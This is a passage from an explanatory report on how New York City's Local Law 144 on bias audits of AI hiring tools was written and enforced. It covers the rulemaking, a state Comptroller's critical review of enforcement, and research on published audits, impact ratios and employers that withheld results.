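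Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, an auditing company, had warned in her comments on DCWP's first draft that bias in one occupation can cancel out bias in another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for nursing jobs, and the same numbers apply for engineering jobs. The tool advances 60 women and 40 men for nursing, and 40 women and 60 men for engineering. The less-selected sex has an impact ratio of 0.67 in each occupation, but when the two occupations are combined, 100 men and 100 women advance and the ratio is 1.00.

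DCWP was firmer about publication. The Chamber and BSA wanted employers to publish only a general statement on adverse impact. BSA argued that detailed figures might discourage people in groups selected less often from applying and companies from auditing thoroughly. The final rules still required the figures and added the number of applicants in each category, which BABL AI had requested so that readers could judge how reliable a score-based ratio was.

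### Two delays

The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. DCWP first postponed enforcement to 15 April while it revised the rules, then to 5 July when it issued the final version. ADP had asked for at least 180 days after the rules were adopted, and the Chamber for a grace period of at least a year from April, but they got about three months. The delays left applicants without the law's protection for half a year but did not change what employers eventually had to do.

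### What became of S.T.O.P.'s demands

The table compares the final law and rules with the main demands that S.T.O.P. and its partners made in November 2020.

| Demand | Result | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Cover any software that helps to make employment decisions | Not met | The employer must use the output alone, weight it most or use it to overrule another conclusion |
| Cover promotions, schedules and raises | Partly met | The law covers hiring and promotion only |
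| Require independent auditors | Met | The rules exclude anyone who works for the vendor or employer |
| Set a clear audit standard | Partly met | The rules prescribe calculations but no pass mark |
| Test accessibility for disabled applicants | Not met | The required categories are sex and race or ethnicity |
| Look for less discriminatory alternatives | Not met | The minimum audit does not include this |
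| Ban biased tools | Not met | An employer may keep using a tool after a poor result |
| Make vendors and employers jointly liable | Not met | The duties fall on employers and employment agencies |
| Publish as much of the results as possible | Partly met | Employers publish a summary and may keep the full audit private |
| Let applicants sue under the law | Not met | The statute only preserves their rights under other laws |

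Only one demand was met in full, largely because the December revision ruled out the in-house audits that the September draft would have allowed. The Council had also dealt with one of Cahn's objections by moving the audit duty from companies that sell tools to employers that use them, so that it also covered software employers build for themselves.

### S.T.O.P. and the rulemaking

No evidence has emerged that S.T.O.P. took part in writing the rules. DCWP's (2023) transcript of the January hearing lists ten speakers, none from S.T.O.P. The group also wrote none of the letters that DCWP printed ahead of the online comments on the December draft. S.T.O.P.'s *Full Testimony & Memos Archive*, though incomplete, lists no submission on the rules either.

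These records show that the Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology fought the narrow definition during the rulemaking, but not that S.T.O.P. did. They also do not show whether S.T.O.P. spoke at DCWP's earlier hearing in November 2022.

On 29 June 2023, six days before enforcement began, S.T.O.P. issued a press release that called the audits "civil rights theater" and repeated its demand for a moratorium. Cahn said companies and auditors were free to claim that their technology "passes whatever audits they invent". The release also said, incorrectly, that S.T.O.P. had asked Mayor Adams for a veto, when the mayor at the time was Bill de Blasio.

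That would have been a fair description of the bill in 2020, but by June 2023 it was wrong about the core of the audit. The auditor must calculate the impact ratios and may add other tests, but cannot substitute a more favorable test for the ratios. The employer must publish the required figures even if the auditor adds other tests.

Cahn's point about the word "passes" was stronger. Because there is no pass mark, a company could call even a very low ratio a pass without breaking the audit law, although readers could see the published figure and disagree. The rules also set no standard for the quality of test data, and Resolution Economics had warned DCWP that someone could construct such data to make a biased tool look fair.

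The release did not mention the narrowed definition, which would have given Cahn a better example of companies making "their own rules". It said the law "requires companies to disclose and audit AI used in hiring", but an employer that gave two tools equal weight might not have to audit either.

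## What did reviews of the law's enforcement find?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on DCWP's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and the Commission on Human Rights. They also read DCWP's procedures, made test complaints by phone and rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt describe these methods in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

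### Why so few people complained

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. A DCWP spokesperson told a reporter in September 2024 that the agency had received none, so both probably came after that.

Complaints may be few because violations are few, because applicants don't know that software screened them, or because they can't get a complaint to the right office. The Comptroller's staff tested the last possibility by calling 311, the city's line for information and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate reports that three of the twelve calls reached DCWP, eight went to the state Labor Department, and one ended with advice to complain to the employer.

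Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but they show that DCWP could not treat the lack of complaints as a sign of compliance. The staff also found the online instructions unclear, and the system did not record most of their test calls as complaints about hiring tools. Better routing would help only applicants who know they have something to report.

### One violation or seventeen?

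In one check of its own, DCWP reviewed 32 companies from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write that these involved audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

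The 17 findings are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the figures don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also came from companies that had already published something. The findings show that DCWP overlooked possible faults in documents it reviewed, but not how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't.

DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for its reviews and could ask the Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. According to DLA Piper, it used neither when deciding whether the companies had complied.

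Six months before the report came out, DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Her testimony supports S.T.O.P.'s 2021 warning about capacity, although the warning named the wrong agency. A lack of money doesn't fully explain the poor review, because the workbook already existed and the technology office had advised DCWP on its rules.

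Mayuga also told the Council that the department took an "education-first approach", listing roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights advocates, and notices to community groups and business associations. But the Comptroller's staff found minimal outreach. The accounts may be compatible, because most of the work Mayuga listed took place while DCWP was writing or introducing the rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, summarise the criticism as a failure to sustain the outreach.

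### What DCWP agreed to change

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten and part of another. The department promised to clarify how to file a complaint, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint from receipt to resolution. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in investigations.

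DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified, though it said it might look at some. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are a good reason to set priorities, but the lack of evidence is a weak reason because DCWP had turned down the work most likely to produce it.

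Sources disagree on whether DCWP may investigate without a complaint. A group of researchers wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no such power, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP can at least read what employers post online, as it did in its review of the 32 companies.

### When a missing audit proves nothing

The most direct attempt to measure compliance started less than four months after enforcement began. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

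| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law.

The sample doesn't represent all New York employers. It was mostly organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates, along with leading internship providers and employers found in an earlier search for audits. Including the last group probably raised the proportion with an audit. The count of notices may be too low, because the students didn't apply for jobs and so couldn't see notices that employers sent directly to applicants.

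Even a perfect search could not have produced a rate of non-compliance, because an outsider usually can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply to it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They give seven possible explanations for a missing document, with different legal consequences under the statute and DCWP's rules.

| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
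|---|---|
| It doesn't use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has had an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
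| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The compliance rate depends on how many employers the law covers, which is unknown. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. Some employers may also publish audits they don't need. One posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not an automated employment decision tool.

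Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not check those answers.

The study also tested an assumption behind Julia Stoyanovich's case for the law, that employers would tell applicants about the tools and applicants would understand. The students often failed to find the documents and described the search as frustrating. Some of what they took for notices were statements that the company did not use such tools. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the employer collected, and none of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide what to do.

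### Audits that employers may have withheld

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct published reports, and only nine were below 0.8, the federal four-fifths threshold. The tools may rarely have produced large disparities, or employers with poor results may have kept them private.

The researchers suspected the second explanation. They calculated that using a tool unlawfully for a year would cost at most $547,500 in daily penalties, while a published low ratio could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer to risk the penalty. An employer that expected DCWP not to enforce the law had even more reason to do so.

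There is some evidence that this happened. Before the students began their search, one employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but the rules require employers to keep a summary up for six months after the last use. If it used a covered tool at any time after enforcement began in July 2023, it removed the summary too soon.

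For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. According to Wright and colleagues' account of the interviews, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some believed many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, did not meet the four-fifths rule for adverse impact.

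Interviewees also described problems that a reader could not detect in a published table:

- Software vendors were reluctant to release the data, sometimes because of non-disclosure agreements.
- Auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which DCWP's rules forbid.
- One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female.
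- Some employers had early audits done by another department of the same company.

One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. The interviews were anonymous and the sample was small, so they can't show how common these problems were. Auditors also have a commercial interest in a broader law, but their complaints about data and independence resemble faults that the Comptroller's staff later reported.

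Several interviewees said the audits had also helped by prompting companies to document their systems and think harder about how they used AI, even where the published report was of little use to applicants.

### What 116 published audits could show

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the researchers worked for the ACLU, whose New York affiliate had campaigned for stricter rules, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

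Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure isn't directly comparable to the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios rather than audits. If ten audits reported 20 ratios each, and five of the audits had one low ratio each, half of the audits would contain a low ratio but only 2.5% of the ratios would be low.

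All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. Some may have been due to chance, since an audit that compares many small groups is likely to produce an occasional low ratio even if the tool treats everyone alike. The 53% figure is a reason to investigate those tools but doesn't show that half of them discriminate.

Other figures were hard to interpret because auditors applied the impact ratio formula differently. The ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1.00. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1.00, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

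In a hypothetical audit, a very small group has a selection rate of 0.60, and two larger groups have rates of 0.50 and 0.42. The lowest ratio is 0.70 if the auditor uses the small group as the comparison (0.42 ÷ 0.60), and 0.84 if the auditor uses the next group (0.42 ÷ 0.50). The first result is below the four-fifths threshold and the second is above it, even though the tool's selections are the same in both calculations.

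Another problem was that about 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for fictional applicants, so the scores did not measure how the tool treats real people.

Most reports used historical data, but they had problems too. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools, all carried out by DCI, that appeared to share some results. DCWP allows audits to pool data from several employers, which could explain the overlap. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

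### The applicants missing from the figures

The biggest gap concerned people who had not stated their race or sex. DCWP's rules exclude them from the ratios, and 83% of the audits reported at least some such people. In several audits, they outnumbered the applicants with complete information.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with missing information could change the results. For each group, they assumed that all of these applicants belonged to it. They then calculated the group's lowest possible selection rate by assuming that none of them advanced, and its highest by assuming that all of them did.

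Lowest rate = known members who advanced ÷ (known members + applicants with missing information)

Highest rate = (known members who advanced + applicants with missing information) ÷ (known members + applicants with missing information)

Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 200 of 400 women, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 1.00. If those 200 were all women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 200 ÷ 600, or 0.33, and their ratio would be 0.67. If all of them had advanced instead, the ratio would be 1.33.

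Under this test's assumption, which the researchers acknowledged was extreme, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead divided the applicants with missing information among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Neither percentage estimates how many tools were biased. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the applicants with missing information advanced, which the rules don't require.

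The researchers also looked for signs that employers were renewing their audits. They had 25 reports from 2023 and found a 2024 successor for 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, so the missing successors are another case of null compliance. Every covered employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and the researchers could not find that date for 86% of the audits, which is a clearer sign of poor compliance.

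### Did the law encourage biased tools?

S.T.O.P. had predicted that vendors would use compliance to reassure customers, and that more employers would then buy biased software. There is evidence for the first prediction. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another finding concerned an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic information was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

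It is unknown whether such claims increased sales, because none of the three studies measured how many employers used hiring software before and after the law took effect. Anecdotes suggest that some employers used less of it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, similarly said people had told him they were giving up AI tools. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, said many clients had contacted it with concerns about the law.

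These accounts are weak evidence against S.T.O.P.'s prediction. Companies that consult a large law firm are probably more cautious than most, and use of the software could be growing elsewhere even if a few companies gave it up. Giving up the software also doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer. Some of Schulman's clients, in fields such as private equity, feared a return to recruiting through alumni networks and word of mouth, which had not brought them diverse applicants.

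### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from DCWP and noted that the department's funding and staff had grown. More staff would ease the shortage that Mayuga described, but the warning concerned DCWP's work in general and is not evidence of a fine under Local Law 144.

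The Comptroller's office reported on the city's use of AI again in 2026. The new report, which City & State (2026) covered in August, dealt with the tools that city agencies use themselves and did not follow up on the hiring law.

Cunningham and Witt reviewed Local Law 144 the same month and mentioned no fines, investigations or rule changes since the Comptroller's audit. They warned employers that enforcement could tighten quickly "if DCWP implements the audit's recommendations".
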